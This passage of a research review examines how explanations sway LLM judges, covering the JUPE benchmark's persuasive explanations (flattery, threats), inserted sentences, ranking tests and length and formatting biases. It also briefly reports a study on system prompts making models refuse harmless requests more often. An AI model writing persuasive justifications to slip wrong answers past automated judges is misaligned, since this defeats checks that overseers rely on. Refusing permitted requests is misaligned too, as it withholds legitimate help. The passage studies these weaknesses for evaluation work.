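If length is a poor guide, a selector could instead use ratings of the reasoning itself. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such ratings predict good decisions. Agents used historical market data to debate how to divide money among shares, and the researchers measured how each portfolio did over the next quarter. GPT-5, without knowing the financial result, rated the reasoning from 0 to 1 on logical validity, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal argument.

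Across 210 runs, the ratings were almost unrelated to total return (a correlation of 0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) or to return relative to risk (0.07). Both correlations were too small to distinguish from chance.

In a separate comparison, more structured prompts raised the average rating from 0.72 to 0.84. These prompts told agents to number their claims and cite evidence for each, which is close to what raises the rating. The agents presented their arguments better, and the score for evidence rose from 0.51 to 0.85, but the score for logical validity fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Returns didn't improve either. Over 35 market scenarios, a simple average of three agents' portfolios returned 4.2% a quarter with basic prompts and 4.1% with the most structured ones.

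The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than 210 runs might suggest. The ratings hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.02 around an average of 0.84, while returns ranged from −19% to 25%. Much of that range comes from differences between market periods, so comparing pairs of runs from the same period is a fairer test. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that when the rating rises by 0.12, the return could be anywhere from 1.4 percentage points lower to 1.6 points higher. A gain of 1.6 points would be large relative to the average return of 2.1%, so the study cannot rule out a worthwhile benefit.

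*The Price of Thought* (2026) had the same difficulty when it tested whether extra reasoning improves trading by language models. Trading results were better with more reasoning in six of its nine comparisons and worse in three, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out zero effect in any of them.

Markets also differ from questions with one right answer. Sound reasoning about the potatoes gives 50 kg every time, but a well-argued portfolio can lose money because of unpredictable news. Share prices already reflect most public information, so even excellent reasoning from that information may earn nothing extra. Huang and colleagues add that some choices, such as holding cash, are easy to defend but earn little. Their study shows that a model can give high marks to well-presented reasoning that has no measurable payoff, but it cannot show that good reasoning doesn't help find a correct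 answer.

### What sound reasoning is worth

A valid argument from true premises always reaches a true conclusion, so a selector that could reliably recognise such arguments would need no other evidence. Even an imperfect check is useful if correct candidates pass it more often than wrong ones. The judge that Ji and colleagues tested ranked candidates slightly better when it saw justifications as well as answers than when it saw only the answers.

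Feng and colleagues found that the share of failed steps in a model's reasoning predicts correctness better than length does. They had a model divide each piece of reasoning into steps and mark those that belonged to abandoned attempts as failed. Across all ten models, reasoning with a smaller share of failed steps was more likely to be correct. Generating 64 responses per question and picking the one with the smallest share raised accuracy on a mathematics contest by up to 10%, more than picking by length did.

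A selector may be unable to use this sign, because a justification written for others to read usually leaves out the abandoned attempts. The measure also misses errors like the one in the potato argument. A step counts as failed only if the model abandoned it, so a model that reasons from a false premise without backtracking can produce no failed steps.

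## What an explanation does to the verdict on a single answer

A judge that reads a justification might use it to find a mistake, or might accept the answer because the reasoning sounds right. Two studies from 2026 tested which happens by showing a judge the same answer with and without the reasoning. One used written questions and the other used questions about images. In both, the judge assessed each answer on its own.

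### Factual questions with and without reasoning

Tu and colleagues, who reported the mistake about the Green Day video, had three Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 answer 500 questions from each of four test sets. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain factual questions, while GSM8K and MATH500 contain mathematics problems.

Ten models then acted as judges. Each saw a question and a short answer, either alone or with the answering model's raw reasoning, including its hesitations and repeated checks. Judges were supposed to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, which meant rejecting an answer they thought was only probably right. They had to give this verdict immediately, without working through the question first.

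The smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, answered 23.2% of the Natural Questions correctly. The table shows how five of the judges assessed its answers, first without the reasoning and then with it. All figures are percentages of all 500 answers.

| Judge | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 65.8 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 → 93.2 | 59.0 → 70.8 | 2.4 → 0.8 |
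| GPT-4o | 44.0 → 41.2 | 23.4 → 22.0 | 2.6 → 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 → 18.8 | 22.0 → 5.8 | 2.2 → 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 → 35.4 | 34.6 → 18.0 | 2.0 → 5.8 |

Tu and colleagues class GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges because of their size and accuracy on such questions. All seven weaker judges accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning. On 34% of the questions, the Qwen3-8B judge rejected a wrong answer shown alone but accepted it when shown the reasoning too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this on 0.6% of the questions, and on 16.6% it accepted a wrong answer shown alone but rejected it with the reasoning.

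One example suggests how the reasoning helped the strong judges. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but the expected answer was 1957. Its reasoning included a note that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. A judge that saw only "1958" had no such warning. Polished justifications usually omit such doubts, so the strong judges' improvement may not carry over to systems that show judges only those justifications.

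Claude's extra caution also led it to reject 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. These rejections rose from only 2.2% to 10.2% of all answers because fewer than a quarter of the answers were correct. Hesitant reasoning in the explanations may have contributed to the increase, since the judge was instructed to accept only what it was sure of.

Strong judges resisted some models' reasoning, but not DeepSeek-V3.1's. Its answers to Natural Questions were correct 46.4% of the time, and all six judges that Tu and colleagues tested accepted many more of them after seeing the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate rose from 52.8% to 91.6% and Claude's from 48.8% to 69.8%. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance of its own answers rose from 46.0% to 95.8%. Acceptance also rose for all six judges on GSM8K, where most of the answers were correct. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks well structured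 even when it is wrong, but they did not test this.

A model can accept reasoning it has just written about as often as reasoning it reads as a separate judge. In a separate run, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged the same kind of output as a separate judge with the reasoning in view.

### Unrelated sentences in the reasoning

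To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences of general knowledge into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The sentences said, for example, that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days and that adults have 206 bones. In other versions, they made some of the sentences false, for example by changing the 365 days to 100.

The table shows the percentage of answers that judges accepted on a set of Natural Questions where 44.8% of the answers were correct. The inserted sentences came at the start of the reasoning unless the heading gives another position.

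| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true sentences | Four true sentences, at the end | One sentence made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that judges respond to both fluency and factual accuracy. The evidence for fluency is less direct than that suggests, because each inserted sentence is itself fluent. The insertion instead breaks the connection between the reasoning and the question. A judge may also have good reason to doubt a model that starts answering a question about a pop video by describing the Earth's orbit.

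False sentences usually lowered acceptance further, but more of them did not always lower it more. GPT-4o accepted 7.8% of answers in the version labelled as having three false sentences and 23.4% in the version labelled as having all four. Mislabelling may partly explain this, because in the texts that the paper prints, "wrong_3" contains four false statements and "wrong_all" contains three.

The experiment also doesn't show that the judges became better at catching errors, because Tu and colleagues don't report acceptance separately for correct and wrong answers. Added text can evidently lead a judge to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. When the four true but irrelevant sentences came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of all answers, although 44.8% were correct, so it must have rejected nearly every correct answer.

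### Questions about images

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that read images as well as text, and so could check an explanation against the image. The main set of its benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered each question once, getting 96 wrong and 84 right.

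Fourteen models judged these answers. Each saw the image, the question and the answer, then chose "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues counted either "incorrect" label as a rejection. They then added an explanation of about 80 to 100 words and kept everything else the same.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote three kinds of explanation to support its answers. A plain explanation was a justification written after the answer, while a chain of thought was reasoning written together with it. For a persuasive explanation, the model rewrote its reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or an appeal to experts. As controls, Cai and colleagues used a generic passage about "key visual elements" that never mentioned the answer, and an explanation taken from a different question in the same field.

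| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generic passage | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

A judge's correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Plain explanations lowered this rate by 12.7 percentage points on average, about as much as deliberate persuasion did (12.5 points). Three models rated how much rhetoric the persuasive texts contained, and the ratings were unrelated to how well each technique worked. Threats lowered the rate by 15.2 points, and a technique that packed in information lowered it by 14.4. A sincere explanation of a wrong answer can therefore mislead a judge as much as a deliberate attempt to mislead it.

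Explanations also changed verdicts that had seemed firm. When a supporting explanation was attached, judges accepted 36–39% of the wrong answers that they called "definitely incorrect" without one. Instability in the verdicts explains at most a small part of this change. The order of the four labels varied and a few judges chose their words partly at random, but judges accepted only 10% of the same answers when the generic passage was attached.

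To raise acceptance, an explanation apparently has to support the particular answer. In the controls, the generic passage made judges slightly stricter, and a mismatched explanation made them reject more than half of the correct answers, so they were not simply rewarding extra text. Judges in the inserted-sentence experiment likewise penalized text that did not fit the question.

How strongly an explanation supports the answer seems to matter less. Cai and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer, from 0 to 1. Plain explanations scored 0.695 and chains of thought 0.489, yet chains of thought lowered the correct rejection rate slightly more. Both controls scored below 0.04.

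Explanations can even take the place of evidence. Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones for 11 of the judges. Without an explanation, these judges rejected 59.9% of the wrong answers and 54.3% of the correct ones, so they could barely tell them apart. With a plain explanation, they rejected 37.1% of the wrong answers and 29.6% of the correct ones, so they accepted most answers about images they could not see.

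The effect appeared across different explanation writers and sets of questions. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations, the correct rejection rate fell by 12.4 points. On 120 separate questions about objects in everyday scenes, with explanations by Grok 4.6, it fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. Drawing a red box around the wrong object named in the answer reduced the rate to 50.3%.

Cai and colleagues also tested six judges with the answer and explanation combined in one continuous response, which is how candidates in an agent system often arrive. They converted the four labels to a scale from 0 to 100. A plain explanation raised the average rating of a wrong answer by 22.7 points in this format, compared with 14.1 points when the judge received the answer and the explanation separately.

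### Telling answers apart and being ready to accept

Explanations made the judges reject fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. The judges may have become more lenient, or better or worse at telling the two apart, or both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish between kinds of stimuli, separates these possibilities.

Suppose a judge gives every answer an internal score for how right it looks. The scores of wrong answers form a bell curve, and the scores of correct answers form another of the same width, centred on a higher value. The curves overlap because some wrong answers look right. The judge accepts any answer that scores above a threshold.

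Discriminability, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for the width of a bell curve). If *d*′ is 0, the judge cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative *c* means the judge is biased towards accepting, and the lower *c* is, the less support an answer needs to be accepted.

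We can't observe the scores, but we can calculate both quantities from two rejection rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 because half the curve lies below its centre, and *z*(84%) is about 1 because about 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre.

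If we place the midpoint at zero, the wrong answers centre on −*d*′/2 and the correct ones on +*d*′/2. The threshold is at *c*, so its distance from each centre gives

*z*(CRR) = *c* + *d*′/2

*z*(IRR) = *c* − *d*′/2

Subtracting one line from the other gives the discriminability, and averaging them gives the criterion:

*d*′ = *z*(CRR) − *z*(IRR)

*c* = ½[*z*(CRR) + *z*(IRR)]

Cai and colleagues used these formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out for psychology researchers in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The formulas give the following results for the average rejection rates in JUPE.

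| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| IRR | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| *z*(CRR) | −0.192 | −0.533 |
| *z*(IRR) | −0.729 | −1.146 |
| *d*′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| *c* | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The criterion falls by 0.38, while discriminability barely changes. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge and then averaged them, which gives a fall of 0.39 in *c* and a rise of 0.04 in *d*′. On average, the explanations made the judges more willing to accept an answer without clearly changing how well they told correct answers from wrong ones.

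The 95% confidence interval for the discriminability estimate runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so explanations may have helped the judges somewhat or harmed them a little. The calculation also assumes two bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rejection rates is not enough to confirm that assumption.

The judges were not good at this task to begin with. By the same theory, a judge with a *d*′ of 0.54 would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one only about 65% of the time. A change in the criterion alone would not alter that figure if every answer came with an equally helpful explanation. The figure would fall, however, if wrong answers came with full explanations and correct ones with short ones.

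People respond to explanations in a similar way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment whose participants could not check a model's answers. They accepted more of the answers, correct or not, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to another decision models make, whether to refuse a request. If a model starts refusing both dangerous and harmless requests more often, it may look safer when it has only become more inclined to refuse.

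### Why overall accuracy hides the change

The average accuracy of the JUPE judges fell by less than two points when they saw supporting explanations, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, even though their correct rejection rate fell by 12.7 points. Accuracy fell less because the judges also rejected fewer correct answers. With plain explanations, an average judge wrongly accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but wrongly rejected about 9 fewer of the 84 correct ones, a net increase of about 3 mistakes in 180 verdicts.

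Whether explanations seem to improve the same judges' accuracy depends on how many of the answers are correct. With the rejection rates in JUPE, adding explanations would lower accuracy from 49.3% to 41.2% if 80% of the answers were wrong, but raise it from 69.8% to 75.9% if 80% were correct.

Tu and colleagues' results on GSM8K show this. Qwen3-8B answered 94.0% of the problems correctly. When it judged its own answers, seeing the reasoning raised its share of correct verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6%. But with the reasoning it accepted 99% of all answers, and accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%. Of the 30 wrong answers, it rejected 18 without the reasoning and only 4 with it.

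Tu and colleagues also made a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to the harder MATH500 problems. On this set, seeing the reasoning lowered the same judge's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%. The judge accepted 53% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and 84% when it also saw the reasoning.

The same shift distorts results when developers use a judge to measure how often a model is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of answers a judge accepts depends on both of its error rates. If *θ* is the true share of correct answers, the judge accepts

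*θ*(1 − IRR) + (1 − *θ*)(1 − CRR)

In JUPE, *θ* is 84/180, or 46.7%. The average judge would therefore report an accuracy of 66.5% without explanations and 78.3% with plain ones, although the answers are identical. A developer who had measured the judge's error rates on answers with known labels could rearrange the formula to recover the true accuracy, but only if those answers came with the same kind of explanation as the ones being judged. Correcting the 78.3% with the error rates from answers without explanations gives an impossible accuracy of 108%.

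### Which judges are affected most

The effect varied widely among the JUPE judges. Eight were open models (anyone can download them) with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and their average correct rejection rate fell by about 20 points. With plain explanations, Qwen3-VL-2B fell the most, from 66.7% to 27.1%. The other six were commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Four of them lost between 4 and 13 points, depending on the model and the type of explanation, and two rejected more wrong answers than they did without explanations.

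Part of this difference arises because GPT-5.4 mini started with a low rejection rate. When it judged its own answers without explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong ones, so that rate could not fall by 20 points. Its criterion still moved clearly towards acceptance.

The two exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter whenever text accompanied the answer, by nearly the same amount for a supporting explanation as for the generic passage, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna kept roughly the same criterion but became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With plain explanations, its rejection rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5% for wrong answers and fell from 22.6% to 16.7% for correct ones. It improved with the generic passage too, so the content of the explanations can't be the whole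 reason. On the questions about everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered its correct rejection rate from 75.0% to 70.8%.

A judge's accuracy on the questions did not predict whether it would resist the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash answered 73.9% of the main questions correctly, more than any other judge, but lost 7.6 points with plain explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 47.2% correctly.

Cai and colleagues tested the role of knowledge more directly with 70 easy questions, for which GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers. When asked to solve the questions themselves, the judges got 93.2% right. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given. Adding persuasive explanations lowered this to 77%, and 11 of the 14 judges rejected fewer wrong answers. The rejection rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had solved every question, still fell by about 6 points. The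 overall drop was about half as large as on the main set, so knowing the answer helps, but a judge that can solve a question does not necessarily use that ability when it judges someone else's answer. Cai and colleagues tried telling judges to use it, along with other remedies, with mixed results.

The strong judges in Tu and colleagues' study also look different when analyzed with the signal detection formulas. The table shows their results on Natural Questions in the same measures, first without the reasoning and then with it.

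| Judge | Source of the answers | CRR (%) | IRR (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50 → 14 | 16 → 4 | 1.02 → 0.65 | −0.50 → −1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 71 → 92 | 9 → 44 | 1.88 → 1.59 | −0.37 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83 → 13 | 6 → 3 | 2.50 → 0.68 | −0.30 → −1.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88 → 37 | 8 → 22 | 2.59 → 0.42 | −0.10 → −0.55 |

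Claude's verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers matched the answer key 84.0% of the time when it saw the reasoning, up from 75.8% without it. Agreement rose because Claude became much stricter and 77% of the answers were wrong; its discriminability did not rise. Tu and colleagues treat such gains as a sign that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. Claude may well have found real errors in individual cases, as with the date of Toyota's arrival, but its rejections of correct answers offset any resulting gain in discriminability.

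The results with DeepSeek's reasoning are more worrying than the average shift in JUPE. Judges shown this reasoning became readier to accept answers and also lost most of their ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Claude accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than it did without the reasoning. Explanations therefore don't always leave discriminability almost unchanged, as they did on average in JUPE.

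Other research supports the broad claim that stronger judges are harder to sway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared how far harmless padding biased the verdicts of eight judges. Its measure of this bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. All eight judges showed some bias.

Most of these results come from judges that could do little or no reasoning before they answered. Tu and colleagues allowed none, and Cai and colleagues set the commercial models to the lowest level of reasoning available. When Cai and colleagues asked six of the open judges to reason step by step first, plain explanations still raised the average rating of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 without that step. Reasoning first also raised these judges' ratings of wrong answers that came with no explanation.

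Longer reasoning can lead a small judge to follow another model's faulty argument. *SLMJury* (2026) gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B either 10 tokens or up to 8,192 to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. With the larger limit, its accuracy on one test set, GSM-Plus, fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. The errors clustered on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where the judge accepted the plausible steps. On a different task, working out what a pronoun refers to, longer reasoning raised another small model's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

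None of these experiments tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026 using their full reasoning. Those models may be less swayed by explanations, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was. A developer can test a particular judge by running the same comparison on answers already known to be correct or wrong, and reporting the rejection rate for each group separately.

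## Choosing between rivals when one is better argued

A judge that assesses a single answer can accept or reject it, but a selector has to put one candidate ahead of the others, so only the differences between candidates matter. If explanations raised the selector's opinion of every candidate by the same amount, the same candidate would still win. Explanations mislead a selector only when a wrong candidate gains more from its justification than the correct one does. That could easily happen in the potato puzzle, where two agents support 50 kg with one line and two support 99 kg with a full calculation.

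### What an unequal gain costs

The two bell curves behind *d*′ can also model a choice between candidates. Suppose a judge scores each candidate on how correct it looks and picks the one with the highest score. Wrong candidates score 0 on average and correct ones score *d*′, both with a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose the wrong candidate's justification raises its score by *b* more than the correct candidate's justification does.

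Against one wrong rival, the correct candidate leads by *d*′ − *b* on average. The lead combines the random variation in two scores, so its standard deviation is √2. The judge chooses correctly when the lead is above zero, which has the probability

P(correct) = Φ((*d*′ − *b*)/√2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, so it reverses the function *z* used earlier.

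Against three wrong rivals, the correct candidate has to beat all of them. If each rival has the advantage *b*, the probability is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*′) Φ(*x* − *b*)³ d*x*

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For every score *x* that the correct candidate might get, the integral multiplies the likelihood of that score by the chance that all three rivals fall below it. The table gives the results for a *d*′ of 1.

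| Advantage *b* | One wrong rival | Three wrong rivals, one with the advantage | Three wrong rivals, all with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.39 | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The value 0.39 represents the advantage that a wrong candidate with an explanation has over a correct one without. It is the average amount by which plain explanations lowered the decision criterion in experiments by Cai and colleagues. This advantage lowers the judge's chance of a correct choice by 9 percentage points against one rival and by 12 points against three rivals that share it. When *b* equals *d*′, the judge does no better than a random pick in either case. The judges in those experiments had a *d*′ of only about 0.54. At that level, an advantage of 0.39 lowers the chance of a correct choice between two candidates from 65% to 54%.

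The model treats the scores as independent, but three agents that make the same mistake often write similar arguments, which a judge will tend to score alike. If their scores were identical, the three would count as one rival, and the chances of a correct choice would be those in the first column. The model also leaves out the order of the candidates and gives every wrong answer the same average score. Most importantly, it assumes that a judge scores each candidate separately. A judge that reads the candidates together might use one to find the mistake in another, or might take agreement among three of them as evidence. The figure of 0.39 comes from judges that saw one answer at a time, so it is only illustrative here.

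### Which answers gain more

Explanations do not always favour the wrong answer. Cai and colleagues report rejection rates for each of their three question types, and the signal detection formulas convert these rates into separate gains for wrong and correct answers. The last column shows the model's resulting prediction of how often a judge would choose correctly between two candidates, first without explanations and then with a plain explanation for both.

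| Type of question | Gain for wrong answers | Gain for correct answers | Expected correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.21 | 0.45 | 64% → 70% |
| Medical images | 0.26 | 0.41 | 59% → 63% |
| Pictures that invite false reports | 0.55 | 0.40 | 73% → 69% |

Explanations would help a selector slightly with charts and medical images, and hurt it slightly with pictures that lead models to report things that aren't there. These rough estimates average over 14 judges and only 180 questions in total, so the differences between image types may be due to chance.

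Some models' reasoning favours their wrong answers much more. In the study by Tu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's *d*′ on answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 2.59 to 0.42 when it saw the reasoning. If the whole fall came from unequal gains, the wrong answers gained about 2.2 more than the correct ones. The model would then predict that Claude chooses correctly between two of DeepSeek's answers 97% of the time without the reasoning and 62% with it. Tu and colleagues did not test such choices, and long reasoning may also have made Claude's scores more erratic.

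### Ranking eight candidates

Ji and colleagues tested comparisons directly by having a judge rank sets of eight candidates. They measured what they call rank AUC, the probability that the judge placed a random correct candidate above a random wrong one from the same set. In the model above, rank AUC equals Φ((*d*′ − *b*)/√2). A judge that knew nothing about a question would score 0.5, so a lower score means that the wrong candidates looked better to the judge than the correct ones.

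DeepSeek-V4-Flash first answered each question at least 16 times, and up to 128 times if no correct answer appeared. Availability is the share of these answers that were correct. The same model then ranked the candidates. The main analysis covered 15,336 questions from four test sets and 823,988 pairs of correct and wrong candidates.

Rank AUC was below 0.5 on the questions with the lowest availability and rose steeply as correct answers became more common. Ji and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at 0.5 and completes half of its rise at an availability of 14.7%, or about one correct answer in seven. If such a curve levelled off at 0.9, for example, it would pass 0.7 at that point.

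The number of correct candidates in a set does not fully explain this result, because the judge still did better at higher availability when that number was fixed. When a model often answers a question correctly, a set of eight usually contains several correct candidates, and a judge may notice that their arguments agree. To rule this out, Ji and colleagues repeated the test on 12,184 questions with exactly two correct and six wrong candidates in every set. Half of the judge's improvement was complete at an availability of 12.2%.

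The difference must therefore come from the questions and the candidates they produce. When a model is rarely right, its correct and incorrect justifications tend to be hard to tell apart. The judge may also lack the knowledge to separate them, especially if the same model wrote them. But the pattern also appeared when a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked DeepSeek's candidates, so a weakness specific to DeepSeek as a judge can't fully explain it.

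Rare correct answers aren't always hard to recognise. When DeepSeek ranked candidates written by Mimo, availability explained only about 2% of the variation in rank AUC with Mimo's internal reasoning switched off, but about 93% with it switched on. Average rank AUC was 0.849 in both cases. A developer therefore can't infer from one model's candidates how well the same judge will handle another's. The type of question also matters. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, half of the rise came at an availability of 28.6% for multiple-choice questions and 36.9% for open ones.

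A result below 0.5 can have causes other than convincing wrong arguments. Ji and colleagues counted a candidate as correct if its answer matched the key, even if its justification was faulty. To get varied answers, they also asked the model to consider a different option in each attempt. Some rare correct answers may therefore have come from that prompt or from a guess, and a careful judge could reasonably rank their justifications low. Errors in the answer key would also lower the result. If the key is wrong, few candidates will match it, and a judge would be right to rank them last.

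Other evidence suggests that similar candidates are hard to judge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Judges contradicted themselves about three times as often in the hard version, for example by changing their preference when two answers swapped places. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. When an agent system runs several copies of one model, its selector faces this harder task.

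### How much weight justifications carry

Ji and colleagues tested two further conditions on the 713 sets of candidates, in which the correct ones were always outnumbered. They kept all the text but moved either the answers or the justifications between candidates, so an answer could appear with an argument written for a rival.

| What the judge saw | Rank AUC |
|---|---|
| Answers with their own justifications | 0.684 |
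| Answers only | 0.654 |
| Justifications only | 0.655 |
| Answers moved to other candidates | 0.568 |
| Justifications moved to other candidates | 0.482 |

Adding justifications to the answers improved rank AUC by 0.03, or about 195 more correct comparisons out of 6,488. Moving the justifications so that most correct answers appeared beside an argument from a wrong candidate reduced it to roughly chance. The judge could still see the correct answers, which it had been able to use when it saw only answers, but it no longer ranked them above the others. The justifications therefore strongly influenced the ranking, even though they added little to what the judge could tell from the answers alone.

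The two facts are compatible because answers and justifications mostly carry the same information. A justification usually reveals which answer it supports, so a judge that sees only the justification often knows the answer too. Seeing both adds little unless they conflict, and when they did in this test, the judge followed the justification.

This doesn't prove that the judge ranked badly, since an argument for 99 kg attached to the answer 50 kg is a good reason to doubt that candidate. A stricter test would pair a correct answer with a weak argument for it, and a wrong answer with a strong argument for it. The 713 sets are also unusual, because Ji and colleagues chose many of them for having few correct answers or being difficult to rank. Moving the text between candidates made no clear difference on the questions where correct answers were rarest, presumably because the judge could hardly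 tell the candidates apart even before the text was moved.

### Do judges prefer longer answers?

Early LLM judges often preferred a longer answer even when the extra text added no information. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that each answer contained the same list twice in different words. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

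Newer judges differ in the direction of their bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, and a neutral judge should have called each pair a tie. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each score in the table is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share on which it preferred the shorter or plain one. A score of 0 means no overall preference.

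| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The scores for length come from only 50 pairs, so the small negative ones may not reflect a real preference. Most judges had a much stronger preference for formatting. Two people who compared 30 of the formatted pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. An agent whose instructions call for headings and lists could therefore win more often than one that writes plain paragraphs, regardless of which is right.

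A more recent test found that judges penalised padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded the clearer answer and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they asked again without padding. All five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, switched away from the padded answer often enough to count as biased (clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100), despite an instruction to ignore length. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers.

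A judge can seem to choose well simply because it penalises padding. Lukassen and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark added padding only to the worse answer, so a judge that always penalised it appeared to resist the bias towards padded answers. Penalising padding is reasonable when it makes an answer less clear. But for a selector that should report a correct answer, padding matters only if it changes which answer the selector chooses.

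*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length affects how reward models choose between correct and wrong answers. Reward models give each response a numerical score, mainly for use in training. For each school mathematics problem, the paper compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. A model with no length preference would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. An older model based on DeBERTa chose at random between the two answers of similar length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had trained them on data designed to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

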